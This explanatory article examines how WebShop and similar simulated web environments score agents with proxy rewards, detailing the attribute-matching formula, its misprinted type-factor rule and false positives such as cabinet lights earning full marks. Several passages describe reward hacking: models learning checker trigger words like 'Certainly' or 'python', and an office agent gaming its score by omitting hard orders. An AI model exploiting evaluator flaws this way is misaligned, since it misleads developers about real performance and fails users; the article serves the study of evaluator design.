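# Proxy rewards in simulated web environments: attribute-matching scores and how agents over-optimise them

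## Why simulated web tasks are scored by substitutes

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on websites. It reads a page, then searches, clicks or types, and repeats this until it finishes or gives up. In most agents today, a language model chooses these actions. Developers train and test agents largely on simulated websites, because a live shop changes from day to day and a wrong click there can spend somebody's money. Each simulated site comes with a program that scores what the agent did in place of a human judge, and that score can be wrong.

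Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built WebShop, one of the most widely used of these sites. They filled the simulated store with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon and paid crowd workers to write 12,087 shopping instructions for it.

### One purchase, from instruction to "Buy"

One instruction is to buy white blackout shades that are 66 inches wide, 66 inches high and easy to install. A person given this task first searched with the measurements written out in words, opened a product, and went back. Product pages often abbreviate "inches" and "width" to symbols, so the shopper searched again for "66 x 66 blackout shades", opened a different product, selected the right size and the white blackout version, and clicked "Buy". The shopper took eight actions and scored 1.0, the maximum. An agent that Yao and colleagues trained searched with a near copy of the instruction, opened one product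 and bought it without choosing a size or colour. It took three actions and scored 0.2.

Each of these attempts is an episode, which runs from the instruction to the final action. The environment is the simulated store together with the program that scores purchases. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action, given the instruction and the current page. The reward is the program's score, which WebShop gives only once, when the agent clicks "Buy". The agent gets no separate signal about whether its search query was poor or whether it opened the wrong product.

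### How an agent learns from a score

In reinforcement learning, the agent tries a task many times with some randomness in its choices, the environment scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. A common current version compares several attempts at the same task. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty scoring programs, defines each attempt's "advantage" as its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

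Suppose four attempts to buy the blackout shades score 1.0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, for an average of 0.4. The perfect purchase has an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each, so training moves the policy towards the perfect purchase. If the four attempts instead score 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, the purchase that scored 0.2 has an advantage of about +1.7, and training pushes the policy towards it just as strongly, because the advantage is calculated only from the scores. Yao and colleagues used an older method, which compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward, but there too the score is the only evidence of quality used in training.

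### Why the score is automatic

Yao and colleagues wanted an environment with "automatically computable" feedback. Scoring by hand would have been slow. Their reinforcement learning ran for 100,000 steps, and their agents took between five and nine steps to finish an episode, so a training run included more than ten thousand purchases. At one minute per purchase, a person would need over 160 hours to judge them all, and would have to repeat the work each time a researcher changed the agent. Agents also produce episodes much faster than people do. When Yao and colleagues ran their agents on the real Amazon site, an episode took under eight seconds, while human shoppers on real sites averaged 815. They scored the purchases in that test by hand, but it covered only 100 instructions.

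Shopping is fairly easy to score because a purchase ends with a definite product. For agents that operate ordinary desktop software, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* that having people check the final screen is slow and costly, and that a hand-written check, such as searching a page's code for a particular element, rarely works for the next application.

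The true objective is what the user wants from a task, whether or not anything measures it. A proxy reward is the computable score that stands in for that objective. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the true objective as r* and the proxy as r̃, and call the difference r* − r̃ the proxy gap. A gap need not be harmful. If the proxy ranks episodes in the same order as the user would, an agent that improves on the proxy will mostly improve for the user too, even if every individual score is off. Problems start when the order differs, which they call reward misspecification. A designer probably can't rule this out, because any practical score discards information. WebShop computes its reward from text about a product's type, attributes, options and price, so two purchases that agree on these score the same, however much they differ for the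 buyer.

### Three kinds of evaluator

The evaluator is the program or model that scores an episode. WebShop's evaluator uses attribute matching. It counts how many of the requested properties the purchased product appears to have, and lowers the score if the product is the wrong type.

In other environments, the evaluator compares the agent's final answer with a reference answer, or inspects the site afterwards to see whether, for example, the right forum post now exists. WebArena, a set of simulated websites for browsing tasks, relies mostly on checks like these.

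Many web tasks have no single right answer to match, so developers increasingly score them with a judge model, a language model that reads a record of the episode and gives a verdict. *Weblica* (2026), which describes a collection of training environments for agents that work from screenshots, is typical. Its judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, receives the task, the agent's actions and the resulting screenshots, and decides whether the agent succeeded. Its verdicts agreed with human ones 88% of the time. The *Weblica* team also used the judge to select 51,700 successful attempts for a model to imitate, so its mistakes could also enter the training through these examples. The judge that Sumyk and Kosovan use receives only the instruction and the final screenshot, with no record of how the agent got there.

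All these evaluators can produce false positives, where an episode scores as a success although the agent did not do what the user asked, and false negatives, where an episode scores as a failure although the agent did. Matching programs are prone to false negatives because the same answer can be written as different strings, such as "1/2" and "0.5". On one set of mathematics problems that Gupta and Joshi report, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. They warn against assuming that all programs and models differ in this way. The direction of an evaluator's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model.

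### Measuring an agent and training it

Researchers use the same score to measure agents and to train them. To measure a finished agent, they run it on a fixed set of tasks and report its average score. An evaluator can be good enough for measurement but still unfit for training.

Take an evaluator that wrongly accepts 5% of failures and wrongly rejects 10% of successes, whatever the agent does. An agent that truly completes 40% of its tasks will score about 39%, and one that completes 50% will score 47.5%. The numbers are slightly off, the ranking is right, and for most purposes nobody is misled. Training survives errors of this sort as well. In the model that Gupta and Joshi set out, the learning signal shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85, which means slower learning in the same direction. Real models can put up with a good deal more. In one experiment they cite, researchers flipped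 the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a language model still climbed from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with clean rewards. (A different model collapsed at 30%, so the tolerance is not something to count on.)

All of this assumes that errors are random. The outcome changes when an error depends on something the agent can do. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained two small language models to add and subtract decimals, and deliberately made the checker also accept any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and kept doing mostly correct arithmetic, but its accuracy stalled at what Gupta and Joshi give as 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a checker without this flaw. When the word was "python", the model began writing Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy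 fell to 0.6%.

Vetting an evaluator in advance can miss this problem, because such a collapse can happen even if false positives are very rare at the start. A test of the checker on the untrained model's answers could have shown an error rate close to zero. False positives increased because training made the behaviour that triggered them common.

False negatives did much less damage than false positives. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker reject correct answers in a particular format, the model stopped using that format and performed about as well as it did with clean training. Sumyk and Kosovan expect the same asymmetry for desktop agents, because a false positive reinforces the wrong behaviour while a false negative mostly makes rewards rarer. Not every false positive is dangerous, however. The model did not adopt a trigger word that worked only half the time, because the advantage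 was too small.

Decimal sums are very different from shopping, and the experimenters introduced the flaw deliberately, but there is also some evidence from unintended flaws. Egashira and colleagues cite an earlier study of mathematics checkers by Huang and others. In that study, language-model checkers were more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed set of answers, but produced worse models when used to supply the training reward.

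The two uses also overlap. A developer who tries fifty versions of an agent and keeps the one with the highest score is still optimising for the score, even without training anything, because a version that happens to trigger more false positives is more likely to be chosen.

### Goodhart's law

The general form of this problem is called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

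The economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, made the original remark in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody tries to use it for control, and later described the remark as a joke in a footnote. A few years earlier, the Bank had found a seemingly stable statistical relation between the money supply, incomes and interest rates, and this was one of its arguments for lifting direct limits on bank lending in 1971. Banks then began to compete for deposits by offering much more attractive interest rates, money grew far faster than the relation implied, and the relation broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart noticed that the same thing was happening abroad, and that the relation that failed worst was nearly always the one for the measure of money the central bank had chosen to guide its policy.

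The familiar wording of Goodhart's law came from later writers. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Keith Hoskin reformulated Goodhart's remark in 1996, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it in 1997 with *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on the auditing of British universities. The familiar wording is too strong as a universal statement, because Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that under some conditions the goal keeps rising however hard one optimises the proxy.

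The shared name tends to obscure one difference between Goodhart's banks and a web agent. The bankers knew about the change of policy and responded to it. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm changes the agent's behaviour, and nobody, including the agent, has to intend the result.

### Reward hacking, over-optimisation and ordinary failure

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as an agent discovering an "effective but unintended way to obtain reward". The score may reward something the designer did not want, or a bug in the environment may let the agent skip the task, though the boundary between these causes is fuzzy. Wang and colleagues also cite a stricter, formal definition, which requires that pursuing the proxy lower the true reward. The model that learned to say "Certainly" is a reward hacker in the broad sense, because it gained reward from a behaviour that did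 not help it do the sums. Its arithmetic still improved over training, though less than it could have, and only the "python" model clearly meets the stricter definition. The broad definition is more useful for web tasks, where an agent often gains unearned reward without getting worse at the task.

Over-optimisation is the stage of training in which the proxy reward still rises while the true objective stalls or falls. Detecting it requires a second measurement, so the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. The "python" run would have looked like a success from its reward curve alone.

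Neither term covers an agent that is bad at its task. The agent that bought the wrong blackout shades did a poor job and got a poor score, so the score roughly reflected the result. A poor job with a high score is harder to classify. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) describes a simulated office task in which an agent must record a set of orders and is scored on the fraction of its submitted orders that it has marked complete. One agent recorded all six orders from genuine evidence, but got two quantities wrong and left one entry without evidence. It marked all six complete, so it scored 1.0 even though only half of the entries were right. This was an honest failure that the score was too crude to catch. An agent can also reach 1.0 by leaving the difficult orders out of its submission, which is a hack. The gap between the score and the true result can be equally large in both cases, so telling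 them apart requires looking at what the agent did.

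## How WebShop scores a purchase

When an agent clicks "Buy", WebShop computes the reward by comparing the purchased product with a stored record of what the shopper is supposed to want: a few descriptive tags, often a size or colour, and a price limit. The tags and any size or colour come from one target product, whose details a crowd worker saw while writing the instruction. The reward calculation doesn't use the wording of the instruction, so an agent can follow the instruction faithfully and still lose points wherever it differs from the record.

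### The store and its hidden attributes

Yao and colleagues collected their 1.18 million products from five Amazon departments (fashion, beauty, electronics, furniture and food) by searching for sub-category names such as "Pendants and Chandeliers". The main text of their paper gives the number of names as 113, but the appendix gives it as 313. Each product page shows a title, a description and a price, and some also offer buying options such as size, colour or number of items per pack. Products have an average of 0.67 options each, so at least a third have none.

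The agent searches for products by keyword, and the search engine returns the 50 products whose text best matches the query, ten per page. The agent never sees the products' attributes, which WebShop uses only for scoring.

An attribute in WebShop is a short phrase that describes a property of the product. Amazon does not supply these phrases in a usable form, so Yao and colleagues mined them from the listings. They scored every pair of adjacent words in the titles and descriptions by TF-IDF, a standard measure of how characteristic a phrase is of a text. In its simplest form, TF-IDF is the number of times the phrase occurs in the text multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the phrase. The score is therefore high for phrases that are frequent in a few listings and absent from the rest, and zero for phrases that occur in every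 listing.

The statistic also picks up many useless word pairs, so Yao and colleagues read the top 200 for each product category and deleted the bad ones by hand. They kept a phrase only if it made sense as something the product is, has or is good for. They rejected "oz ml" and "men women", which mean nothing on their own, and "hair color", which is readable but too general to describe a product. "Dry skin" passed because a cream can be good for dry skin.

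This left a pool of 670 attributes for the whole store. The average product has 3.1 of them, so the average attribute applies to roughly 5,500 products. A typical attribute therefore does little to narrow down the choice of product.

### From one product to an instruction

Yao and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write the 12,087 instructions at 15 cents each. A worker saw the target's title, category, attributes and options, ticked the attributes and options to ask for, and wrote a request that included them. The researchers asked workers to include at least one attribute, preferably more, and not to put too much of the title into the request. In April 2022, during the collection, they added a note inviting workers to paraphrase so that the requests would sound more natural.

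The ticked boxes become the scored requirements. In the paper's main example, a shopper asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are "good in rain weather" and have "puffy soles", for less than 90 dollars. The stored record has two attributes, "waterproof" and "soft sole", and one option, the colour "black and blue". ("Waterproof" does not quite fit a method that mined word pairs.) The agent has to infer that a soft sole matches the request for puffy soles.

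Sometimes a worker's paraphrase describes the wrong product. The public dataset *webshop state reward pairs* records WebShop purchases and the separate components of each reward. In one example, the instruction asks for easy-to-use rose gold hair extensions, but a pack of needles for fitting hair extensions earned the full reward. The needles matched the target's category and most of the nouns in its title, so the target was probably a similar tool that the worker had described badly. An agent that bought actual hair extensions would have followed the instruction better but might well have scored lower.

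The environment, not the worker, sets the price limit. It chooses a limit above the target's price and adds it to the end of the request. According to *ExpeL* (2023), which describes an agent that learns from its earlier attempts, the released program picks both the limit and the product prices at random from ranges. The same purchase can therefore be within budget in one copy of the store and over budget in another. *ExpeL* replaced the random draws with averages to make its experiments repeatable.

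The price limits are often generous. In the recorded purchases, a $34.72 deodorant had a limit of $140, and a pair of men's lounge pants priced at $14.99 to $17.99 had a limit of $40. Both purchases matched the target's title completely, so they were almost certainly the targets.

### The reward formula

At the end of an episode, WebShop calculates:

reward = type factor × (attributes matched + options matched + price point) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

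The type factor is 1 if the purchase appears to be the right kind of product, and 0.5, 0.1 or 0 if it does not. The price point is 1 if the price is at or below the limit and 0 otherwise, and the "+ 1" in the denominator accounts for this point. The result is always between 0 and 1.

Every requirement in the fraction counts equally, so the weight of each depends on how many others the worker ticked. The price counts for a fifth of the reward in an instruction with three attributes and one option, and for half in an instruction with one attribute and no option. One recorded instruction asks for an AC adapter with output protection. The buyer chose an adapter that the program did not credit with output protection, but the purchase still scored 0.5 because the price was low enough.

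Most purchases easily earn the point for price. When Yao and colleagues tested their agents on the real Amazon site, they included a simple rule that searches with the whole instruction, opens the first result and buys it without choosing any options. The rule stayed within the price limit on 90% of purchases, and their trained agents did so on 96% and 100%. The point is also all or nothing. One buyer found a desktop computer with everything requested at $949.99, against a limit of $910, and scored 0.75, the same score it would have received at $5,000.

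Some of the prices look wrong. In the recorded purchases, a 4.5-ounce bag of popcorn, an alarm clock, a tinted moisturizer and a dining table with two chairs all cost exactly $100, presumably a default for listings with no price. The popcorn failed a $40 limit as a result. The alarm clock earned the point for price even though the request asked for a price "lower than" $100, because the formula accepts a price equal to the limit.

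### The sneakers, bought several ways

The sneaker instruction has two attributes, one option and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. The purchases below are invented examples, scored with the formula.

| Purchase | Attributes matched | Options matched | Price point | Type factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterproof sneakers with soft soles, black and blue, $80 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
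| The same sneakers in red | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Black-and-blue sneakers with soft soles, not waterproof, $80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| The right sneakers in the right colour, $95 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Red sneakers with hard soles, not waterproof, $40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Waterproof phone case, black and blue, $20, type factor 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| The same phone case, type factor 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

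Three different mistakes each lower the score by 0.25. Someone who wants shoes for wet weather would probably mind a leaking pair more than a red pair, but the formula cannot give the leak a larger penalty.

The red sneakers with hard soles earn 0.25 for being sneakers and being cheap enough. The agent that bought the wrong blackout shades in three actions probably earned its 0.2 in a similar way, since meeting the price limit alone earns 0.2 when an instruction has four other requirements. In a second example from Yao and colleagues, the agent was shopping for a hand-painted pillow cover. It again bought the first product it opened without choosing any options, and scored 0.25.

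The formula needs a type factor because, without one, the phone case would score 0.75, the same as the right sneakers in the wrong colour.

### The type factor

Yao and colleagues introduce the type factor with a comparison of butter and plant-based meat. Both may be cruelty-free, non-GMO and sold in packs of two, so a score that only counted attributes and options would be the same for both. The type factor is meant to catch such cases by comparing the purchase's category and title with the target's. Amazon files each product under a chain of headings, such as Beauty & Personal Care > Skin Care > Eyes > Wrinkle Pads & Patches, and two products of the same type should have similar chains. For the titles, a language-processing program picks out the nouns in both, and their overlap gives a number from 0 (no nouns in common) to 1.

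The appendix to the WebShop paper gives the rule for setting the factor from these comparisons. The factor is 0 if the titles have no overlap and 0.1 if the overlap is below 0.1. It is 0.5 if the overlap is above 0.2 and the products match in both their broad department and their detailed category. Otherwise it is 1.

The condition for 0.5 must be a misprint. If an agent buys the target itself, the titles and categories are identical, so the printed rule gives a factor of 0.5 and the agent can earn at most half the full reward. A product from the wrong category with a title overlap of 0.15 would get a factor of 1. The published results can't have come from this rule, because expert human shoppers earned the full reward on 59.6% of the instructions.

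Later papers give different versions of the rule. *Generative Prompt Internalization* (2024), which uses WebShop as one of its tests, repeats the reversed condition. *AgentBench* (2023), a set of tests for language-model agents, and *ExpeL* both give the opposite condition, in which the factor is 0.5 if the overlap is at most 0.2 and neither the query nor the category matches. *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025) omits the query and the category, so any overlap from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the reward.

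In the *AgentBench* version, the query is the sub-category name that Yao and colleagues searched for when they collected the product from Amazon, not what the agent typed. Two products match if they came from the same search.

Each purchase record includes the title overlap, the results of the two matching checks and the resulting factor, which is enough to choose between these versions. The deodorant with the $140 limit had an overlap of 1 and matched in both query and category. Its factor was 1, but the rule in the WebShop paper gives 0.5. A pack of coaxial cables had an overlap of only 0.15 and a different query, but its category matched, and its factor was also 1. This rules out the version that uses only the title, while the *AgentBench* version fits both cases.

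The factor starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 if a purchase fails all three of these checks: the same query, a matching category and a title overlap above 0.2. A title overlap below 0.1 reduces the factor to 0.1, and no overlap reduces it to 0, even for products in the same category.

Researchers who ran the released program will have got scores from this rule, whatever formula they printed in their papers. Anyone who wrote a new evaluator from the formula in the WebShop paper would get quite different scores.

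The corrected rule still makes mistakes in both directions. One instruction was to buy light-blue women's shoes in size 10.5 with memory foam. The buyer chose light-blue women's sneakers in that size, and the program credited every attribute and option and the price. But the query and category differed from the target's and the title overlap was 0.17, so the factor of 0.5 halved a perfect score. Another shopper wanted a yellow travel-sized bag and bought a set of yellow travel toiletry bags, which met two of the three requirements. The query and category matched, but the title overlap was 0.08, so the factor of 0.1 reduced the reward from 0.67 to 0.07.

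In a more worrying case, the request was for a universal remote control with batteries included, and the buyer purchased a set of six under-cabinet kitchen LED lights. The product's title mentions a universal remote control and 18 batteries because the lights come with them. The query and category correctly failed to match, but the title overlap was 0.23, just over the threshold of 0.2, and this alone was enough for a factor of 1. The program also found the requested attribute, and the price was within the limit, so the lights earned the full reward. Amazon sellers tend to fill their titles with words customers might search for, which makes the threshold easier to pass than it sounds.

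The category check is also loose. The released WebShop program treats two categories as matching if their chains share at least two headings. By that standard, an eye patch and a face scrub count as the same type of product if Amazon files both under Beauty & Personal Care and then Skin Care.

### How the program matches attributes and options

The WebShop paper writes the matched attributes as the intersection of the requested attributes and those of the purchased product. Read literally, this counts only identical phrases, so a requested attribute of "easy to install" would not match a product tagged "easy install".

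The released program is less strict. It uses fuzzy matching, which counts two strings as a match if they are similar enough. The program first compares each requested attribute with the purchased product's hidden attributes. If none is similar enough, it searches for the phrase in the product's title and description. A product can therefore earn credit for an attribute that the mining never assigned to it, if the seller used the phrase in the listing.

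The program also uses fuzzy matching for options, but the recorded purchases suggest that it counts only options the agent has clicked. One instruction asks for a "powder fresh" Mitchum antiperspirant, and the buyer found one with "Powder Fresh" in its title. The purchase got credit for the attribute and the price but not the option, and scored 0.67. The page had no options to click, so nothing the buyer did there could have raised the score, even though the product, judging by its listing, was exactly what the customer asked for.

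An agent trained on this reward therefore has an incentive to look for products that offer the requested property as a button, and to click that button even when the title already states the property. This habit is mostly sensible on a real shopping site, where a buyer who wants a shirt in blue has to select blue if it comes in five colours. It makes less sense for a product that comes in only one version.

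Fuzzy matching can still miss an option that is worded differently. One shopper asked for a 150-foot HDMI cable, and the buyer selected "150 feet" on the product page. The program did not count the option as matched, presumably because the target's listing uses a different wording for the length. The opposite error also occurs. A request for a California king mattress set with a 4-inch foundation had two options in its record. The log shows the buyer selecting the mattress size but not a foundation, yet the program credited both options and gave the full reward. It is unclear why the second option matched.

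### Full marks for a different product

An agent can earn the reward without finding the target. Yao and colleagues point out that a worker may have written "I want a red shirt" while looking at one specific red shirt, but many other shirts would fit the request. An evaluator that accepted only the target would mark those purchases as failures. *AgentBench* gives the same reason for using a matching score.

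One can estimate how often this matters from an experiment in the WebShop paper. Yao and colleagues built an oracle, a program with access to the hidden attributes and the reward function. Given a search query, the oracle tries every combination of options for every product in the results and buys whichever scores highest. With the full instruction text as the query, it earned the full reward on 85.4% of the 500 test instructions.

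Yao and colleagues report, however, that when they searched with this same instruction text, the target was not among the 50 results more than half of the time. So for more than half of the instructions, the oracle could not have bought the target. If the test instructions are typical, it earned full marks with some other product on more than a third of them.

Many of these will have been perfectly good purchases. The attributes are coarse, the type check is loose and the price limit is generous, so more than one of the store's million-plus products probably qualified. But the cabinet lights also belong in this group, since they earned full marks without being the target. The scoring rule treats the second red shirt the same as a product that merely has the right words in its listing.

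Even with an expert human shopper's last query, the oracle earned the full reward on only 87.8% of the instructions. On the rest, none of the 50 products in the search results could earn the full reward with any choice of options. An agent can therefore score below 1 because its search did not return a suitable product, and it then has to search again to reach the full reward.

### Task score and success rate

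Researchers summarise an agent's rewards in two numbers. The task score is the average reward over all episodes, multiplied by 100. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the reward is exactly 1. Partial credit raises the task score but not the success rate.

Task score and success rate can differ greatly. An agent that always buys the right sneakers in the wrong colour has a task score of 75 and a success rate of zero. An agent that makes a perfect purchase three times out of four and otherwise buys something completely unrelated also has a task score of 75, but its success rate is 75%. Most customers would prefer the second agent, at least if they can return the unrelated items.

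Real results show the same gap in a milder form. In WebShop, a rule that buys the first search result had a task score of 45.6 and a success rate of 9.6%. Perfect purchases contributed only 9.6 of the 45.6 points, so nearly four fifths of the rule's task score was partial credit. Its imperfect purchases earned about 0.40 on average, even though it never chooses an option. Expert human shoppers had a task score of 82.1 and a success rate of 59.6%, so only about a quarter of their score was partial credit.

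| Shopper | Task score | Success rate | Average reward when below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the first search result | 45.6 | 9.6% | 0.40 |
| Agent trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% | 0.47 |
| Expert human shoppers | 82.1 | 59.6% | 0.56 |

The last column is the task score minus the success rate, divided by the percentage of episodes that did not succeed.

Task score and success rate can rank agents differently. Yao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised their agent's task score while its success rate fell slightly. *AgentBench* measures WebShop performance by reward, which corresponds to the task score. *T2PO* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which still uses WebShop to train language-model agents, treats a falling success rate as a sign that training has collapsed.

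The success rate is the stricter number, but it comes from the same evaluator and has the same errors, so the cabinet lights count as a success and the light-blue shoes as a failure. It is also more sensitive to small mistakes in the evaluator, because one unmatched phrase turns a success into a failure. For the Mitchum antiperspirant, the missing button removed a third of a point in the task score calculation and made the purchase count as a failure.

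## How well the WebShop score agrees with human judgement

The cabinet lights and the Mitchum antiperspirant are single purchases, and a score can be badly wrong on a few purchases and still right on most. Yao and colleagues tested this by rescoring 200 purchases by hand, and concluded that the automatic score is a "reasonably close lower bound" on real performance. Their check shows that the program often scored suitable products too low, but it was very unlikely to reveal the opposite error, a high score for an unsuitable product.

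### The hand check

Yao and colleagues drew 100 purchases at random from the recordings of average crowd workers and 100 from those of experts. Thirteen workers qualified for the shopping task by averaging more than 0.75 on five practice purchases, and the best seven counted as experts. To avoid bias, the graders finished their own scoring before they looked at the program's scores.

The graders used the same formula as the program, with separate scores for attributes, options, price and product type. The main difference was that graders could accept a synonym or similar wording when the requested phrase appeared nowhere in the listing. If the shopper wanted something "lightweight" and the listing said "easy carry", the grader gave credit and the program did not. But graders gave no credit for choosing blue when the page also offered the requested cyan.

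| Shoppers | Scored by | Price | Type | Attributes | Options | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Program | 95.0 | 92.9 | 71.7 | 50.5 | 74.9 |
| Average | Graders | 95.0 | 93.8 | 75.3 | 57.0 | 76.3 |
| Expert | Program | 100.0 | 100.0 | 78.1 | 56.1 | 81.5 |
| Expert | Graders | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.2 | 66.8 | 89.9 |

The program's scores matched the graders' exactly on price and almost exactly on type. Nearly all the differences were in attributes and options, where the program has to match different phrases that mean the same thing.

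For average workers, the program's and graders' overall scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.856, and 87% of the program's scores were within 10% of the grader's. A Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit. For experts, the correlation was 0.773. A straight-line prediction from the program's scores would account for about 73% of the variation in the graders' scores for average workers and 60% for experts (the squares of the correlations). Some of that drop is expected, because experts' scores bunch near the top and leave less variation to predict. Correlation also ignores the overall level of the scores, so a program that scored every purchase ten points too low would still have a correlation of 1.

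The program underrated the experts more than the average workers. It scored experts 6.6 points above average workers, about half the 13.6-point gap in the graders' scores. This may be because experts more often found suitable products whose listings used different words from the instructions, while the weaker workers made real mistakes. A common mistake, according to Yao and colleagues, was to search once and settle for the first product they opened. The expert task score of 82.1 in the main WebShop results therefore probably understates how well people shop. An agent could exceed it by finding listings with the right wording, without choosing better products than the experts did.

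The program's overall score of 74.9 for average workers may be wrong. *Learning Language through Interactions with the Digital World* (Yang, 2023), a master's thesis by one of WebShop's creators, describes the same check but gives the score as 72.4 in one table. The lower figure fits the rest of the data better. For experts, the human graders scored both attributes and options about ten points higher than the program did, and their overall score was 8.4 points higher. For average workers, they scored attributes 3.6 points higher and options 6.5 points higher, which should raise the overall score by about three points or more. The published gap is 1.4 points, whereas the gap from 72.4 is 3.9. If 72.4 is right, the program was less accurate for average workers than the WebShop paper suggests, though its error was still larger for experts.

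### Why the check could not find overrated purchases

If the score is a lower bound, the true quality of a purchase is never below it. Consistent with this, Yao and colleagues found that in all 200 episodes the grader's score was at least as high as the program's in every category. But the grading rule made that outcome very likely. The graders used the program's formula and its stored record of what the shopper was supposed to want, but accepted more wordings as matches, so a purchase could easily gain points and had hardly any way to lose them.

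The needles earned full marks even though the instruction asked for hair extensions. The stored record apparently described a tool like the needles, so a grader who compared the purchase with the record would also have given full marks, agreeing with the program's wrong score. To find such errors, the graders would have had to read only the instruction and the product page, and decide whether the customer would accept the product.

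Even graders who were free to take points away might have found no undeserved rewards in a sample of this size. Zero cases in 200 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. That rate is small for measurement, but the WebShop training run included more than ten thousand purchases, so at 1.5% the agent would have learned from at least 150 undeserved rewards. The problem would not have shown in the averages either. If one of the 100 expert purchases had scored 1.0 and deserved 0, it would have raised the program's average by a single point, and the missed synonyms lowered it by much more.

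The other limitation is that all 200 purchases came from people, and they had some knowledge of the score. They were instructed to select the requested options even if the title already stated them, and to make sure that the options appeared almost word for word on the page. They also saw their score after each purchase. This coaching probably made missed synonyms rarer than they would be among ordinary customers. Choosing the experts from the best performers also selected for high scores, so there was some optimisation pressure even in the human purchases.

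The workers were under only weak pressure to raise the score, since their pay did not depend on it. Someone asked to find ankle socks also knows what they are, and has little reason to buy a different product whose listing happens to contain the right phrases. A reinforcement learning agent may begin with some of the same common sense, but training shifts its behaviour towards whatever the score rewards. Human purchases therefore can't show what the agent will buy after 100,000 training steps.

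Yao and colleagues scored some trained agents by hand when testing them on the real Amazon and eBay sites. The graders used the WebShop formula, but the program did not score the same purchases, so the test does not measure how well the human and automatic scores agree.

### A makeup palette and a shirt

Two recorded purchases by an AI agent show how hard it can be to tell whether a score is right. They come from *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which studied how to estimate a new agent's performance from recordings of other agents, without running the new one. Its 640 recorded WebShop episodes had a success rate of 5.0%, or about 32 perfect scores. The paper prints two of the episodes in detail, both by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model.

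In the first episode, the agent had to find makeup palettes that are easy to apply, cruelty-free and long-lasting, for less than $40. It searched, went back, and then searched for the placeholder "<query>", which it should have replaced with search terms. After another malformed search and a sensible one, it opened a product, rejected it, repeated its query and went to the next page of results. There it opened a second product, selected "set-a", looked at the features, and switched to "set-b". At the final step, it wrote in its reasoning that the results "do not match the current goal", then clicked "Buy" and scored 1.0.

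The instruction names three attributes, a price limit and no options, so the reward must have been 1 × (3 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1.0. If the stored record contains no options, as the wording suggests, the agent's hesitation between the two sets did not affect the match.

The evidence that this is a false positive is weak. The printed record does not include the palette's description, and the agent was a poor judge. Its final reasoning even described a product page as a page of results. The palette may have been exactly what the customer wanted. Liu and colleagues draw the more cautious conclusion that an agent's stated belief, its action and its reward need not agree. This matters for training because a simple reinforcement learning method would make all sixteen actions more probable, including the placeholder search and the decision to buy a product that the agent had just described as unsuitable.

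The shirt is a clearer case. The customer wanted a purple men's shirt in size x-small for under $40, with seven other properties: "wash cold", "machine wash", "polyester heathers", "heathers cotton", "cotton heather", "needle sleeve" and "classic fit". The agent opened a shirt that came in black, navy, dark heather, neon pink and royal blue, in sizes from small to xx-large. It selected "men", bought the shirt without choosing a colour or size, and scored 0.7272….

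That decimal is 8/11. Seven attributes, three options and the price make eleven possible points, so the shirt almost certainly earned eight. The type factor must have been 1, because a factor of 0.5 could not give a reward above 0.5. The missing colour and size explain two of the three lost points. The third could be an unmatched attribute, the "men" option, or the price. Liu and colleagues did not record the separate components and decline to say which requirements matched.

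Several of the seven attributes look like fragments of one standard text about fabric and washing. Three concern heather, a fabric of mixed yarns, and two concern machine washing in cold water. If a seller uses that text for every shirt, any of those shirts can earn most of the points. A purple men's shirt in x-small, within budget, whose description matched only two of the attributes would have scored (2 + 3 + 1) ÷ 11, or about 0.55. That is lower than the score of the shirt the agent bought, which was the wrong colour and size, but most customers would surely prefer the purple one.

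A grader in Yao and colleagues' check would probably have added up the same eleven points and given the shirt 8/11 or perhaps slightly more, so the episode would have counted as agreement between the program and human judgement.

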